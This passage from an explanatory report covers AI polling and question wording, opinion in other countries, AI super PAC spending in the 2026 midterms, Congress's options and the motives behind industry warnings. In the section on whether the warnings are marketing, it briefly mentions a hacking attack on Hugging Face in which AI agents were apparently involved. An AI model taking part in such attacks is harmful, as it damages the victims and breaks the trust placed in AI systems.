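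### How the wording changes the answer

Verasight tested how wording affects support for a law that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It told a random half of its sample that Bernie Sanders had proposed the law and didn't mention him to the other half. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, a gap that could be partly due to chance. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48% when he was named.

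The word "ownership" may affect public support more than Sanders's involvement does. In August 2025, soon after the government took its stake in Intel, Napolitan News Service published *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025). That month another pollster, PUP Research, told The Washington Times (2025) that its online survey of 600 people showed "clear and bipartisan" support for the administration's action. A fund that belongs to "the American public" sounds quite different from a government taking over part of a company, though under Sanders's bill presidential appointees would control the votes.

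Mentioning China also shifts opinion. In a 2024 survey for America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%, after people had considered the threat of Chinese leadership. More recent polls that asked about the trade-off directly found majorities in favor of safety rules. A 2025 Gallup survey, cited by Public Citizen, found that 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of the 2,702 voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even at the possible cost of America's lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows that people do value that lead when asked about it alone. But many don't think America has it. In June, 36% told the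 Pew Research Center (2026) that China was more advanced in AI, and only 12% said the United States was.

Some poll questions push people towards an answer. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, criticises a survey by Blue Rose Research for describing one option as helping technology companies "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". The criticism is fair, and that result is unreliable. But Blue Rose Research (2026) also asked plainly about speed, and 57% of its 6,594 respondents said AI was moving too fast, slightly fewer than in polls by less partisan organisations. Loaded questions are therefore unlikely to explain the widespread wish for a slower pace.

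Respondents to all these polls could state a preference without giving anything up. "Slower" might mean a month's delay or a ten-year ban, and few people have had to say what they would sacrifice for either.

### Opinion in other countries

In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did, compared with 22% in Greece. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting and 47% not. In Pew's American surveys of 2024 and 2026, over 60% lacked confidence. The difference is probably because those surveys offered degrees of confidence instead of a choice between trust and distrust. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

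AI has not yet strongly polarised voters abroad either. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why, given that many expect AI to transform work.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of the AI debate tried to influence the American elections of 3 November through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. These super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

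Leading the Future, the larger network, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each. Stan also counts OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna Brockman, among the largest donors. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which campaigns for stricter rules. Each network has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

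Their biggest fight was over one Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the light-regulation camp did not get a friendlier nominee.

After that the networks mostly avoided close races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

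These are some of the races where AI money or AI itself was prominent. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) tracked most of the spending.

| Race | What happened |
|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her opponent "Data Center Darline", beat Darline Graham despite more than $4 million from the light-regulation side |
| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, unseated Gabe Evans, whom the Public First network had spent $600,000 opposing |
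| Alabama, 2nd District | Shomari Figures, a Democrat, held his seat against Rhett Marques, whom the Public First network had backed with $960,000 in the primary |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Don Davis, a Democrat, beat Laurie Buckhout. Leading the Future had supported her in the primary, and a group wanting stronger AI rules spent $612,000 against her |
| Local votes on data centres | Voters went against the data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures |

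The side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that White could call the next morning. This is weaker evidence about AI money than it seems, because $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing campaigns was crypto money in a single Ohio race. Democrats won almost everywhere, so most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost. The results show that AI money couldn't protect those candidates from a national swing, but not that voters punished them for taking it. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

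The data-centre votes are the clearest expression of opinion, but they concern electricity, water and land as well as AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside certain local races.

### What a Democratic Congress can do

Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both the House and the Senate, which they will control from January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for laws on AI systems and data centres. According to Newsroom America, Hashim expects a bill on frontier models to pass within months and thinks Trump might even sign it.

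Trump can still veto bills, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and at least 29 in the House. Any frontier law before 2029 will therefore probably be one that Trump accepts or that is attached to spending he wants. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI, which gives him some reason to compromise.

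Democrats can investigate without the president's signature. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects a major change in congressional oversight, and committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. They could ask for the unpublished framework on model releases and the evaluation behind the export controls on Fable. The administration might refuse or delay, but keeping them secret would at least become harder. Committees can also demand documents from the companies, which could help settle an argument about the companies' motives.

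### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, or to win rules that suit them. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public. Terry (2026) notes in the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Rivals may see them as a scheme to favour Anthropic, or may simply dislike being regulated.

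One useful test of a company's warnings is whether it gives up money because of them. Anthropic delayed its next training run and withheld products, and OpenAI paused its training twice. A sceptic can answer that scarcity and notoriety also attract customers, and demand for OpenAI's Astra was overwhelming soon after the Hugging Face attack. Evidence from people with nothing to sell is therefore better. Such evidence is plentiful for hacking, because Hugging Face was a real victim and outside investigators read the agents' transcripts. There is no comparable test for the risk of human extinction, so outsiders have to rely much more on judging whether the people warning about it are sincere.

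Internal documents would be the most useful evidence on the accusation that AI companies exaggerate the risk for their own benefit. The accusation would be well founded if a company's researchers privately put the risk far below what its executives say in public, or if its marketing staff had planned the warnings. Private estimates that matched the public ones, or were worse, would refute it. No document of either kind is publicly known. Even proof of a selfish motive would not settle whether the danger was real.

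### Whether calls for light rules are self-interest

Leading the Future's main donors would probably make more money if AI faced fewer rules, so it is reasonable to suspect their motives. That suspicion doesn't apply to everyone on their side. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licensing as academics, and investors in start-ups may sincerely believe that compliance costs would crush small firms. Interests within one company can also conflict. OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter on pacing while its president was paying for a campaign against strict rules.

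The donors say companies can't cope with 50 different sets of state laws. Congress could test how much of their opposition this explains by offering the single national rulebook they ask for, combined with compulsory audits and a power to stop dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act offers roughly this bargain. Donors who mainly object to differing state laws should support such a bill, perhaps after negotiating the details. Self-interest would be the better explanation if they fought every version with binding duties and kept asking Congress only to override state laws.
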